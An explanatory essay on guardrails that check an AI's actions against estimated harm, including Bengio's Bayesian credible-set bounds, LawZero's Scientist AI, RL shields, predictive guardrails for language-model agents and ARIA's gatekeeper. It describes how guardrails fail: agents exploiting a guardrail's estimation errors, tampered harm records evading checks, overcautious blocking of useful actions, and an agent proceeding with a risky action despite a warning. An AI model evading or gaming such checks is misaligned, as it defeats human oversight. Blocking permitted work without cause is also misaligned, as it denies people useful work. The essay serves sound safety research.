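Even if people could find out what any world model predicts about harm, several models might fit everything observed so far and still predict different outcomes for the next action. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) asked in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* whether a guardrail can put an upper limit on the true risk when the correct model is unknown.

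One analogy for the problem is a committee of wise people, each with a different theory of the world. All the theories fit the data equally well, and exactly one is correct, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates of the risk, it may approve a dangerous action because the other estimates can outweigh the correct one. If it uses the highest estimate instead, the result can't be lower than the true risk.

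Some theories are more plausible than others. Bayesian statistics gives each theory a prior, its probability before the data are considered, and a posterior, its probability afterwards. The posterior is proportional to the prior multiplied by the probability of the data under that theory. The least plausible members of a committee can then be ignored, but someone has to decide how implausible a theory must be before ignoring it is safe.

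### Choosing a cautious theory

Suppose that the AI in the chemical plant again proposes to raise the pressure, and that three theories about an old valve remain. With invented numbers:

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The valve is sound | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| The valve is worn | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| The valve is cracked | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.02 |

The products add up to an average risk of 0.0232, most of which comes from the least likely theory. The calculation would be the same if the theories disagreed about the definition of harm. For example, all three might predict the same small leak of steam, but only the third might count it as harm.

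The simpler of the paper's two main results is for independent data, such as repeated rolls of a die, where every observation comes from the same unchanging source and doesn't depend on earlier ones. If the true theory has a prior above zero and no two theories make identical predictions, its posterior approaches 1, so after some number of observations it becomes and remains the most probable theory. From then on, the guardrail can pick the theory with the largest product and use that theory's probability of harm as an upper limit on the true probability.

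This works because the chosen theory's product is at least as large as the true theory's and its posterior is no larger, so its probability of harm must be at least as high. In the example, the guardrail would pick the cracked-valve theory and report a limit of 0.4.

The theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed, which depends on how much the theories' predictions differ. Two theories whose predictions differ only slightly can take a very long time to tell apart. An AI's data are also rarely independent, because its actions affect what it observes next.

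Bengio and colleagues therefore prove another bound that allows the data to change over time and depend on the past. The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps a theory if:

its posterior ≥ α × (its posterior + the posteriors of all theories ranked above it)

The designer chooses α (alpha), a number between 0 and 1. The theories that pass form a credible set, and the guardrail uses the highest probability of harm that any of them predicts. In the example, the theory that the valve is sound always passes. The worn-valve theory passes if α is at most 0.25/0.95, or about 0.26, and the cracked-valve theory passes if α is at most 0.05.

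| α | Theories in the credible set | Upper limit on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Sound | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | Sound, worn | 0.01 |
| 0.04 | Sound, worn, cracked | 0.4 |

If the tolerable risk is 0.02, the guardrail allows the action when α is 0.1 and blocks it when α is 0.04, although the evidence is the same. With α at 0.1, the rule, which is meant to be cautious, is less cautious than averaging. The average risk of 0.0232 would block the action, because the average still gives some weight to the possibility that the valve is cracked.

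### What the guarantee requires

The bound holds at every step and for every proposed action, with probability at least 1 − δ, if:

α < δ × prior of the true theory

Here δ (delta) is the probability of failure that the designer is willing to accept. Misleading evidence can lower the true theory's posterior probability, but strongly misleading evidence is rare. The proof uses this to show that the probability of the posterior ever falling below δ times the theory's prior is at most δ.

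The paper explains this with a share whose price is 1 divided by the true theory's posterior. Mathematically, nobody can expect to profit from holding this share. If its price had more than a 5% chance of rising twentyfold, buying it would be profitable on average, so the chance can be at most 5%. Unless the price rises that much, the true theory stays in the credible set, and the highest estimate in the set is at least as high as the true theory's.

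If the three valve theories each started with a prior of one third, α would have to be below 0.017 for the guarantee to hold with 95% probability. The set would then include the cracked-valve theory, and the guardrail would block the action. The probability that the guarantee holds drops to about 88% when α is 0.04 and about 70% when α is 0.1. If the priors are unequal, a designer who wants to be sure has to use the smallest prior of any theory that might be true.

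A weaker version of the bound doesn't need a credible set. It divides the largest product in the table by δ times the true theory's prior, which gives 0.02/0.0167, or 1.2. This upper limit is useless because no probability can exceed 1.

The extra arithmetic for three theories takes a few seconds, which fits Skalse's claim. But the verdict now also depends on a number that comes from neither the world models nor the definitions of harm.

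### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules in a simulated game based on the bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between the arms of a slot machine without knowing how well each one pays. Each of the machine's ten arms has a list of ten zeros and ones that the agent can see, and a hidden list of the same kind determines the payouts. An arm's average reward is the number of places where its list and the hidden list both have a one, and individual rewards vary randomly around this average.

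There are 1,024 possible hidden lists. The agent initially treats them as equally likely, updates its beliefs after every reward, and tends to choose arms that it expects to give high rewards. An episode lasts up to 25 steps, but if a reward exceeds a certain threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The agent's goal therefore conflicts with its safety.

The researchers compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes. One used the theory with the largest product, another the credible set, and a third the average risk. The fourth calculated the true risk from the hidden list, which the other three did not have. Each guardrail blocked any arm whose estimated risk exceeded a limit, and the episode ended if it blocked every arm.

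The credible-set guardrail rarely blocked anything when α was close to 1, and the agent often died. With α close to 0, it blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned very little. The largest-product rule was similarly overcautious. For intermediate values of α, the credible set performed much like the average, though sometimes the agent both earned less and died more often than with the average. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer the credible set to the average in this game.

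Even the cheating guardrail let many agents die when the limit on the risk of death was 10% per action. If every action carried that much risk, an agent would have a 93% chance of dying within 25 steps.

The formal guarantee requires a much smaller α than the values that worked reasonably well. With 1,024 equally likely lists and a δ of 0.05, α must be below about 0.00005. On the first step, the credible set then contains all 1,024 lists, including the one with ten ones, under which every arm's reward is as high as it could be.

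The explosion threshold in the paper's set-up is about 4.1. An arm can therefore pass a 10% limit on the first step only if its own list contains at most two ones. In about 57% of episodes, none of the ten arms qualifies, so the guardrail ends the episode before the agent pulls an arm. The agent learns about the hidden list only by pulling arms, so it never gets the evidence that would have shown some of them to be safe.

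In a separate test without blocking or deaths, the agent chose arms at random while the researchers compared the credible set's limit with the true risk. For larger values of α, the limit was at least as high as the true risk much more often than the theorem guarantees. But for arms with a true risk of 50%, it was usually too low. The good overall result came from less dangerous arms, where an underestimate would have mattered less. Evaluations of how often a guardrail's limit holds should therefore count dangerous actions separately.

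### When the record of harm is wrong

The data might include a record of whether harm occurred, and the record might be wrong. The paper considers two theories whose predictions differ only in the harm variable, which is 1 when harm has occurred in the first theory and when somebody has recorded harm in the second. As with the two reporters in the vault story, both theories fit the data equally well as long as the records are correct.

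Bengio and colleagues' guardrail blocks an action if either theory in the credible set predicts too much harm. They don't expect the right theory to prevail over the other, but if α is small enough, both will probably stay in the set while the records are correct. If tampering with the records also counts as harm under the right theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

This protection may not last beyond the first failure. Suppose each theory has a posterior of 0.5, and then somebody gets hurt but the log shows no injury. If the right theory gave such a log entry a probability of 1% and the other gave it a probability near 100%, the right theory's posterior falls to about 0.01. With α at 0.04, it drops out of the credible set. With α at 0.001, it drops out after a second false record. After that, the guardrail checks only for harm that somebody will record.

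### Caution that blocks everything

In *Bengio's alignment proposal*, the forum discussion where Greenblatt first raised his objection, one participant pointed out that an AI could be safe by respecting every possible harm predicate, but it would be completely useless, because every action has a result that some predicate would count as harm. The AI needs a range of predicates that includes the right one and still allows it to act. The participant thought specifying this range would be about as hard as learning a single good predicate.

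Another participant was sceptical of this approach even when it considers only theories with a reasonable posterior probability. One such theory might be that harm occurs whenever people wouldn't understand what is going on. This theory is simple, and labelled examples can't easily refute it, because people label the cases they understand. If its posterior probability is 0.05, then any action people wouldn't understand has an average risk of at least 5%, weighting each theory by its posterior. If the check instead uses the highest risk under any theory in a credible set that includes this one, the risk is 100%.

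A supporter of Bengio's approach replied that the posterior would be useful because a designer could choose how plausible a theory must be before the guardrail takes it into account. This threshold, α, could be high when the AI moves furniture and very low when it opens a dam. The sceptic answered that a designer can also vary an ordinary classifier's threshold. The posterior has the advantage of keeping a theory's plausibility separate from the harm it predicts, but the designer still can't tell from it which plausible theories are wrong.

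Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as the first of six open problems. They suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour to the agent. If a mentor boils water every day and nobody gets hurt, theories in which boiling water is always harmful lose support. But demonstrations do little to weaken the theory that harm follows whenever people don't understand what is happening, since people can mostly demonstrate only what they understand.

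### A posterior or a few trained networks

Developers can represent uncertainty much more simply with an ensemble, a group of networks they train separately from different random starting points. If the networks' predictions about an action differ, the guardrail can treat the action as risky. The sceptic in *Bengio's alignment proposal* argued that training a network is roughly like drawing one theory at random from the posterior, so an ensemble would already do most of what Bengio wants.

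In support, a participant recalled that the researcher Adam Gleave had tried a Bayesian method on top of one of DeepMind's large language models in 2021, and that it was no better than an ensemble on the tasks he considered. This is weak evidence because it is a second-hand memory of one experiment. The sceptic also thought that people would use Bayesian methods more widely if they were much better, whereas the supporter thought they were rare because they need so much computation.

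If the sceptic is right about random draws, an ensemble gives a reasonable estimate of the average risk but may miss unlikely theories. The participants mentioned ensembles of only four networks, which would miss the cracked valve about 81% of the time. Reducing this to 5% would take about 60 networks. Achieving the same 5% for a theory with a posterior of 0.00005, the level that the bandit's guarantee requires, would take about 60,000.

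The sceptic accepted that an ensemble of N networks can't establish that a risk is far below 1/N, but expected other problems to matter first. If the theory about confusing actions has a posterior probability of 5%, the guardrail will already block those actions, and finding less likely theories can't change that decision. This argument applies to an AI that does things people don't understand, but it is less relevant to the valve, where the cracked-valve theory is clear and a small ensemble could miss it.

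Bengio is particularly worried that the AI might give a plausible theory almost no probability, because it may then be confidently wrong about harm. Drawing more theories from the same network won't reveal the mistake, because the network will almost never produce the missing one. He considers two other kinds of error less serious. If the AI wrongly considers a false theory plausible, it will be too cautious. If it has the right theories but gives them slightly wrong probabilities, its developers can estimate the error and allow for it.

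He suggests exploring theories to which the network assigns low probability. He also wants the AI to take every published theory into account, so that it can only miss theories that people have missed too. That would be a major improvement if it worked, but it is least reassuring about new technologies whose dangers nobody has thought of yet.

### If the true theory isn't on the list

Both bounds assume that the true theory is among those the guardrail considers. The paper uses a coin-toss example to show what can go wrong when it isn't. The coin is fair, but the only theories considered are that it lands heads 60% of the time and that it lands heads 40% of the time. Each toss multiplies or divides the odds between the theories by 1.5, so the odds rise and fall at random, and each theory's posterior probability comes arbitrarily close to 0 and to 1 infinitely often. If one theory predicted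 that an action was safe and the other that it was harmful, a guardrail's verdict could keep changing for ever.

With other lists of theories, the posterior may settle on the theory closest to the truth, and that theory could still be wrong about a rare accident.

In his original sketch, Bengio considered every possible computer program as a theory, which makes it likely that the truth is among them. But a program's prior would fall as its length grew, for example by half for each extra bit, so the truth's prior may be tiny. If the true theory takes 1,000 bits to write down, about as much as 125 characters of plain text, its prior is around 1 in 10³⁰¹. The guarantee holds only if α is smaller still.

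As data accumulate, theories that predict them badly will drop out of the credible set even with such a small α, but theories that fit the data perfectly and differ only about unobserved harm will remain. For example, the program that adds "and everybody dies if the robot touches the blue cup" to the true theory is only slightly longer than the true theory, so it stays in the set until the robot touches the cup. Covering more theories thus protects against missing the truth but makes overcaution worse.

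A complete theory of the world would also be too large to calculate with. Bengio and colleagues hope to find bounds that need only partial theories, much as people considering a dangerous decision can imagine how it might go wrong without explaining everything else in the world. Such bounds might not require any single theory to be right about everything, but deriving them is another open problem.

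### Finding the cautious theory

A computer can easily go through the bandit's 1,024 theories before every action. With more realistic theories, estimating the posterior and finding a cautious but plausible theory are both open problems. The proposed solution is amortised inference, which means training a neural network in advance to quickly estimate probabilities that would take too long to calculate exactly. The researchers acknowledge that approximating the credible set is much harder than approximating the posterior alone.

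Checking an action is harder when several world models remain plausible. Besides finding the probability of harm in a given model, the check has to find the plausible model in which that probability is highest. Bengio divides this into estimating how plausible each model is and showing that no plausible model predicts harm. Ideally, he would like a mathematical proof that no such model exists, but he would also accept a search good enough that failing to find one inspires confidence.

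The researchers also leave open how to turn a specification in ordinary language into a variable the guardrail can use, and how to allow for errors in the network's estimates, which an agent might learn to exploit. The proof of the bound assumes that the posteriors and the probabilities of harm are exact, so it doesn't cover such errors.

### Harm from doing nothing

The rules so far limit the risk of acting but ignore the risk of not acting. A participant in *Bengio's alignment proposal* objected that an AI following such rules could never pull the lever in a trolley problem, where diverting a runaway trolley kills one person but saves several others. The participant added that comparing the world with and without the AI's intervention might not be enough. If the AI must be confident that acting is better, uncertainty will still bias it toward doing nothing.

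For example, suppose a patient has a 30% risk of dying without a treatment and a 10% risk with it, averaged across the plausible theories, but one of those theories puts the risk with treatment at 40%. If the guardrail compares that worst-case 40% with a fixed 30% for doing nothing, it blocks the treatment, although the treatment is much safer on average.

Another participant replied that an early advanced AI doesn't have to be suitable for emergencies such as a burning aeroplane. It could still invent useful technology and help design safer successors. People also tend to feel worse about harm they cause than about harm they fail to prevent, and an AI with the same tendency might be easier to control than one that tries to correct every injustice it notices. The objector largely agreed but worried about what would happen once AI already runs many important things. The reply seems right for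 a research assistant but wrong for an AI that runs an intensive care unit.

The same participant expected that if the AI never did anything useful, its programmers would probably make it less and less cautious until it did. With a credible set, they could do this by raising α. The guardrail would still produce upper limits on the risk, but these might no longer be meaningfully guaranteed.

### Scientist AI and LawZero in late 2026

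LawZero is trying to turn these ideas into a working system called Scientist AI. In the version that Bengio and colleagues described in 2026, the guardrail uses a neural network to estimate the posterior probability of harm directly. This estimate takes all the theories into account at once, so the guardrail doesn't have to list them and look for the worst one. This approach is closer to the bandit's averaging guardrail than to the one that uses a credible set.

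The new guardrail accounts for the risk of doing nothing by comparing the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), if the AI acts with the log-odds if it abstains. It blocks the action when the first exceeds the second by more than a threshold. The treatment that lowers a patient's average risk from 30% to 10% would pass. But when risks are small, a difference in log-odds reflects the relative change in risk, so an increase from one in a million to two in a million counts about as much as one from one in a thousand to two in a thousand.

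The 2026 paper's main theorem addresses the worry that training might produce a predictor that systematically hides danger. It calls a predictor dangerous if, even behind the guardrail, using it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount. In simplified form, the theorem is:

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If randomly initialised networks are sorted into groups with similar training loss, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training could increase that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion.

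Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because the harms they consider require many coordinated underestimates of risk, which a random network is very unlikely to make. They argue that C is small because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its predictions. Developers also must not choose between versions by measuring their errors after deployment, since this could favour a predictor that makes the world easier to predict. The theorem is simple, so the safety case depends on whether these two arguments hold for real networks.

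The theorem leaves out honest mistakes. It also measures danger by the posterior, which may underestimate a hazard. The designers still have to specify which harmful event the guardrail should prevent. The paper calls this a very difficult normative question, and says that a definition that could withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. According to the paper, an imperfect definition should be enough, because the predictor is never trained to prevent the event and only the guardrail uses the definition.

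In a 2026 interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Bengio called a completely adversarial contest between an agent and a guardrail "hopeless", because an agent trained separately could learn to exploit the guardrail's mistakes. His long-term solution is to build both from the same neural network and train them together. Training could then avoid pushing the agent toward actions the guardrail is uncertain about. The network would also estimate how reliable its own answers are, so the guardrail could reject an action when the estimate of harm was unreliable.

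LawZero's first guardrail will not have this advantage, because it is meant for agents that other companies have trained. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the mathematics probably wouldn't apply to an early, "scrappy" version, because it wouldn't satisfy all the conditions. He still expected it to reduce the risk somewhat and give researchers more time to build a safe agent. The bounds were meant to improve on testing, but a guardrail without a proof, though it can be useful, still has to be tested to establish that it is safe.

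LawZero now has much more money to try this. It started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. In September 2026, BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reported that the two governments were contributing C$300 million, which would help pay for more researchers, a Berlin office and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026). Scientist AI will first serve as a guardrail for systems such as Claude and Gemini.

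## What has happened when action checks were built and tested?

Researchers began building and testing action checks several years before LawZero existed. The first checks ran in small artificial worlds whose rules the researchers knew exactly. Newer ones check the actions of language-model agents in settings too complicated for anyone to write down all the rules, and have produced much more mixed results.

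### Shields computed from a known model

A shield needs an explicit model of the environment and a formal safety rule. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues made shields for agents that learn by trial and error. They wrote each rule in temporal logic and combined it with an abstraction of the environment, a simplified model that keeps the details relevant to the rule.

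To compute a shield, one works backwards from the accidents. For example, an agent might control the inlet valve of a ten-litre tank that must never overflow. The valve lets in between one and two litres a minute and has to stay open for three minutes once it opens. The model gives no probabilities for the flow, so the shield has to allow for two litres every minute. The tank may therefore contain at most eight litres with one minute of filling left, six with two minutes left and four with three minutes left, so the shield lets the agent open the valve only at four litres or less. A check that looked just one minute ahead would also allow it at eight litres, and then the tank would be certain to overflow.

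This computation happens once, before the agent starts work. The shield then looks up which actions it allows in the current state, so each check takes almost no time. If the agent picks a forbidden action, the shield can replace it with an allowed one, such as turning right, as *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes. The shield works this way regardless of how the agent makes its choices.

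In every scenario Alshiekh's team tried, the shielded agents did at least as well as the unshielded ones, and in most they also learned better. One likely reason is that a shielded agent doesn't waste attempts on actions that end in an accident. A shield would reduce performance more in a task where the best route runs close to danger, because it would also block some risky moves that would have turned out well.

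Most of the human effort went into the abstraction. Alshiekh and colleagues considered this effort worthwhile and argued that it is unavoidable when the allowed actions depend on the state of the environment.

The tank's shield tolerates no risk, which is too strict for a game where every move carries some. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) computed the probability of harm instead. They tested their shields in a warehouse with several corridors and in the arcade game Pac-Man, where the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. Their model was a Markov decision process, which lists the states, the actions available in each state and the probability of each possible next state. They calculated the risks with Storm, the model-checking tool that struggled with the striking factories.

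The shield then compares each action with the safest one available. It allows an action if:

δ × risk of the action ≤ lowest risk of any available action

The risk of an action here is calculated assuming that the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards. The designer chooses δ, a number between 0 and 1, and a higher value makes the shield stricter. The safest action always passes, so the agent can always act.

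In the strained chemical plant, easing off carries a risk of 0.0385. Pushing for one more hour and then easing off carries a risk of 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.0385, or about 0.131. With δ at 0.5, the shield blocks pushing, because half of 0.131 is more than 0.0385. With δ at 0.25, it allows pushing. An hour later, it repeats the calculation and allows another hour. An agent that pushes every hour faces a total risk of 50%, even though each check calculates the risk as if the agent will ease off after one more hour. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) takes up the harder problem of making a shield guarantee a limit on the probability of harm itself.

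Jansen and colleagues used Storm to check many models of roughly a million states each, running the checks in parallel for their largest examples. The models could stay that small because they included only the part of the game that affects safety, which is the kind of narrow model Skalse had in mind. A maze with 40 dots has about a trillion combinations of eaten and uneaten dots, but the models could leave these out because dots don't affect whether the player is caught.

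One can also build a shield without knowing how the ghosts behave. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, wrote one as a short logic program for a version of Pac-Man. Twelve sensors estimate whether a ghost is at each position one or two steps away. The program assumes that a ghost can move to any neighbouring cell in each of the next two steps, and that the agent carries out its chosen action and then stands still. One line of the program defines harm as a crash, which happens if a ghost and the agent are in the same cell at the same time.

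Their shield makes dangerous actions less likely instead of forbidding them:

new probability of an action = old probability × P(safe | action) / P(safe)

As an invented example, suppose the agent would go up with probability 0.5, stay with probability 0.3 and go left with probability 0.2, and these actions are safe with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The shield changes the agent's probabilities to about 0.12, 0.44 and 0.44. The risk of a crash falls from 59% to 33%, but the agent still goes up about one time in eight, even though that move ends in a crash 90% of the time. Adjusting the probabilities this way makes learning smoother, but it isn't suitable for a guardrail that has to block rare catastrophes.

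Defining harm and reading the model were trivial in all these worlds because every state had a name such as "ghost in the next cell". The remaining work was building the model, which people did, and running the check, which the computer did. These experiments support Skalse's claim for worlds of this kind, but they can't test Greenblatt's objection because nobody had to find out what the model's states meant.

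### Shields that look ahead in a learned model

Most environments don't come with a list of states and probabilities. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) belongs to a line of work that learns the model from experience, and *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concerns agents that learn only from recorded data. Recorded data can make a cautious shield very restrictive. As with simulated runs, a shield with a limit of 1% needs about 300 harmless recorded uses of an action before it can allow that action.

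Other researchers train a neural network as the world model and run simulations in it. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) describes an earlier method, bounded prescience shielding, which protected agents playing Atari games by querying a simulator of the game before each move. Such a simulator is in effect a perfect world model, but few real tasks have one. A later method, latent shielding, simulates the future inside a learned model, whose states are lists of numbers that people can't interpret. These simulations take less computation than runs of a detailed simulator, so the shield can check further ahead, up to 15 steps.

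Goodall and Belardinelli illustrate the danger of a short horizon with a robot whose shield detects the danger too late to prevent a fall into a vat of acid. But a longer simulation gives the learned model's errors more time to accumulate. Their method therefore stops the simulation early and adds a safety critic, a network that estimates how much harm will follow from the last simulated state. For example, if the simulation ends with the robot on a slippery slope above the vat, the critic can account for a fall that would happen later.

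*Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) shows how such a shield handles states that nobody can read. It uses DreamerV2, a learned world model that did very well on Atari games. A second network, the cost predictor, learns how harmful each of the model's states is. A backup agent learns to keep that harm as low as possible and takes over when the simulations predict a violation.

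The cost predictor is essentially Skalse's proposal to train a network directly on the variables that the definition of harm uses. It suits a video game, where accidents are acceptable and a programmer can write a rule that labels every violation automatically. But it needs examples of harm to learn from, so a shield that starts with no data can't prevent the first accidents, which would be unacceptable in a kitchen.

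The method is "approximate" because the world model is learned and because the shield estimates risk from a limited number of simulations. Running more simulations reduces only the second source of error. By a standard bound, about 265 simulations are enough to estimate the model's probability of harm to within ten percentage points, with 99% confidence. But if the model never predicts that a ghost can come round the corner, more simulations won't reveal that danger.

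When the tank's shield rejects an action, a computation has already shown that a safe one exists. But a learned backup agent has only been trained to avoid harm, and it may be as unprepared for an unfamiliar situation as the agent it replaces.

When a shielded agent still causes an accident, any of these networks may be at fault. The world model may have predicted the wrong future, the cost predictor may have classified a harmful state as harmless, or the safety critic may have failed to detect harm beyond the horizon. Comparing the violations of shielded and unshielded agents shows whether the shield helps, but not which part failed. In a video game, researchers could test the world model by replacing it with the game itself and leaving everything else unchanged. The accidents would stop if the model's predictions had caused them and continue if the fault lay elsewhere.

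### Language models that predict what an action will do

A language model can serve as the world model for an agent that uses a web browser or a phone. Researchers first tried this to make agents more successful, not safer. *SeerGuard* (2026) traces the idea to systems such as WebDreamer and WebWorld. WebDreamer describes the likely result of each action in words and has a language model score it. WebWorld is a simulator of the open web, trained on more than a million interactions.

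SeerGuard is a safety system for phone agents. It screens the user's instruction, then predicts the consequences of each action before the agent takes it. Checking both makes sense because a harmless instruction can lead to a harmful action. For example, an agent asked to free up storage might delete the only copies of the user's photographs.

*SafePred* (2026) describes a similar guardrail for agents that operate a computer. Unlike reactive guardrails, it predicts what will follow an action before judging it, and its developers report that this makes long-term risks easier to recognise. They also tried different language models as the world model and found two weaknesses in open models that had received no special training. These models often lacked the knowledge to predict what an action would do, and they reasoned too poorly to judge the result, often classifying reasonable exploration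 as high risk.

The first weakness is a modelling error. The second is a judging error, and it causes false alarms even when the prediction is right. Training on a stronger model's predictions made a model with eight billion parameters considerably safer, to a level comparable to the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2. But the training labels came from the stronger model and not from observed accidents, so the smaller model may also have learned its blind spots.

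Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined this kind of guardrail more closely in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. They compared three arrangements, illustrated by an agent about to publish a report containing private identifiers. With no prediction, the agent has to notice the problem by itself. With optional advice, it can use a world model to predict what will happen and then follow or ignore the warning. With a mandatory check, the guardrail blocks the report until the agent proposes a version that passes.

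They tested these arrangements on two benchmarks, mostly with the same language model acting as both agent and world model. In HarnessAudit, the agent does digital office work, and an evaluator deducts points when it oversteps its permissions for tools, resources or the flow of information. The safety score is therefore a grade out of 100 and not a percentage of safe tasks. In IS-Bench, the agent does household chores, and the benchmark's own checks decide whether it did them safely. The table shows the change from no prediction to a mandatory check:

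| Agent | Office safety score | Office completion score | Chores completed with confirmed safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The mandatory check made all four agents safer at office work, though two of them completed noticeably less of it. On household chores, it clearly helped only Gemini and made GLM worse. Even in the best household result, two thirds of the chores were either unfinished or not confirmed to be safe. That is very far from what a guardrail might have to guarantee, which is keeping risks to one in a million.

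Optional advice achieved little, partly because the agents seldom asked for it. GPT-5.6-Terra consulted the world model in a quarter of the office tasks and in none of the household tasks. When agents asked for advice on office tasks, they changed their action about nine times in ten, but by the researchers' measure this improved safety in at most one case in five. Qwen and GLM had lower average safety scores on office tasks with the advice than without it.

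The mandatory check also used a lot of computation. The average office task took about 135,000 tokens (the pieces of text a language model reads and writes) without predictions and 850,000 with the check, or 6.3 times as many. Household tasks took 3.2 times as many tokens with the check. A user would probably notice the extra waiting time. By comparison, the tank's shield needs only one lookup per action.

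### Bad predictions or bad use of them?

Zhao and colleagues measured the predictions separately from the agents' behaviour by giving seven language models recordings of earlier runs and asking which actions would break a rule. The models often had high accuracy but missed many of the risky actions, which can happen because most actions are harmless. If 50 of 1,000 actions are risky and a model catches only ten of them, with no false alarms, it is still right 96% of the time.

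The models were generally worse at judging actions further in the future. Several caught far fewer risks beyond the first action, even when their overall accuracy hardly changed. But to say whether the agent's sixth action from now will break a rule, a model has to predict what the agent will do as well as how the environment will respond. The test also scores predictions against a recording of only one possible future, so a warning about a real danger counts as a mistake if the agent happens to avoid it.

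Zhao's team also checked whether the models predicted the right violation. A guardrail might block a report on the grounds that the recipient lacks permission to read it, when the real problem is the private identifiers it contains. The agent could then change the recipient and leave the identifiers in. Several models also became worse at naming the right rule when they had to predict further ahead.

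Another experiment comes close to separating prediction errors from other errors. The researchers ran each proposed action in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment, so the guardrail could use the action's real immediate result instead of a prediction. If wrong predictions about the next step had caused most of the violations, safety should have improved. With Qwen as the agent, the office safety score barely changed, at 84.7 with the sandbox and 85.1 with ordinary predictions. The completion score was about four points lower with the sandbox.

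This suggests that predicting the immediate outcome wasn't the main difficulty in these tasks. It doesn't show that judging the outcome was the main difficulty, because the sandbox version changed both steps at once: it also judged each result with whatever automatic safety checks were available. The remaining violations might have come from consequences several steps later, from rules that the automatic checks didn't cover, or from actions that the guardrail didn't have to check. These scores come from only one of the three agents that the researchers tested this way, and only from office work.

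Surprisingly, safety scores rose when the researchers deliberately spoiled the guardrail's predictions. Replacing its explanations with irrelevant text raised Qwen's safety score by 3.5 points compared with normal predictions, but lowered its completion score by 10.5. Fully inverting the predictions raised the safety score to 90.1 and lowered the completion score to 13.7, and an agent that gets so little done has few opportunities to break a rule.

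A safety score alone therefore can't show that a guardrail's predictions are any good. Mondl's team had the same problem with their medical rules, which blocked nearly every attempt to write data. An evaluation needs to compare a guardrail with one that blocks just as many actions at random, because the predictions add nothing if random blocking prevents as much harm.

Predictions can also make an agent careless. In one recorded run, the agent went ahead without checking anything itself because the world model had predicted no risk. In another, the world model correctly predicted a risk and suggested a way to make the action safer. The agent tried the suggestion, found it impossible to carry out, and took the risky action anyway.

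One response is to train the predictor and the judge together. Zhao and colleagues mention a system called JANUS, which learns to make the predictions that most help the later safety judgment. This could work better than training the two separately, but failures would be harder to diagnose, because a prediction can help the judge reach the right verdict without accurately describing what will happen.

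### ARIA's gatekeeper

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government research funder, set out to build all the parts of guaranteed safe AI at once through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. David Dalrymple, joint first author of the paper that introduced guaranteed safe AI, was the programme's first director. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) described a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system operate only after a proof that the system meets a safety specification.

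AI systems would help experts write the world model and the specification, and people would review every change. Another AI would search for a proof, and a small, formally verified program would check it. The proof would have to cover every plausible starting condition, so it would guarantee the behaviour of a whole AI system, not just the safety of one action. By the end of the programme, Dalrymple hoped to demonstrate this in at least one real application, such as balancing an electricity grid or managing a supply chain.

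His example of a specification uses a causal definition of harm:

P(somebody is harmed if the AI acts, and would not be harmed if it did nothing) < 0.0001

This is the but-for comparison from the medical examples, with doing nothing as the default action, so the designers would have to justify the same assumptions about what would have happened otherwise. The formula also ignores benefits. Suppose that on one day in a thousand, a storm would leave 10,000 homes without power. The AI's action leaves only ten homes without power, but those ten would otherwise have kept it. If losing power counts as harm, that day counts against the AI under the formula, and the AI exceeds the limit.

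The formula does not define "harmed". Dalrymple expected experts in each application to define it with the programme's tools, in the same language they used for the world model. The first part of the programme was to create that language. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists 22 theory projects, seven of them now closed. They were meant to produce a definition of the languages about as long as a dissertation. A further £14.2 million was available for the software and its human interface, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice.

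The applications received less funding. ARIA (2024) planned to spend £5.4 million on a first phase and £8.4 million on a second. Nine teams took part in the first phase, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One of them, SAILS, works on pharmaceutical supply chains. It interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes and identified promising uses for a gatekeeper. This work was mostly modelling and finding out what people need, and ARIA reports no finished gatekeeper from it. The team is still building and testing its systems with industrial partners.

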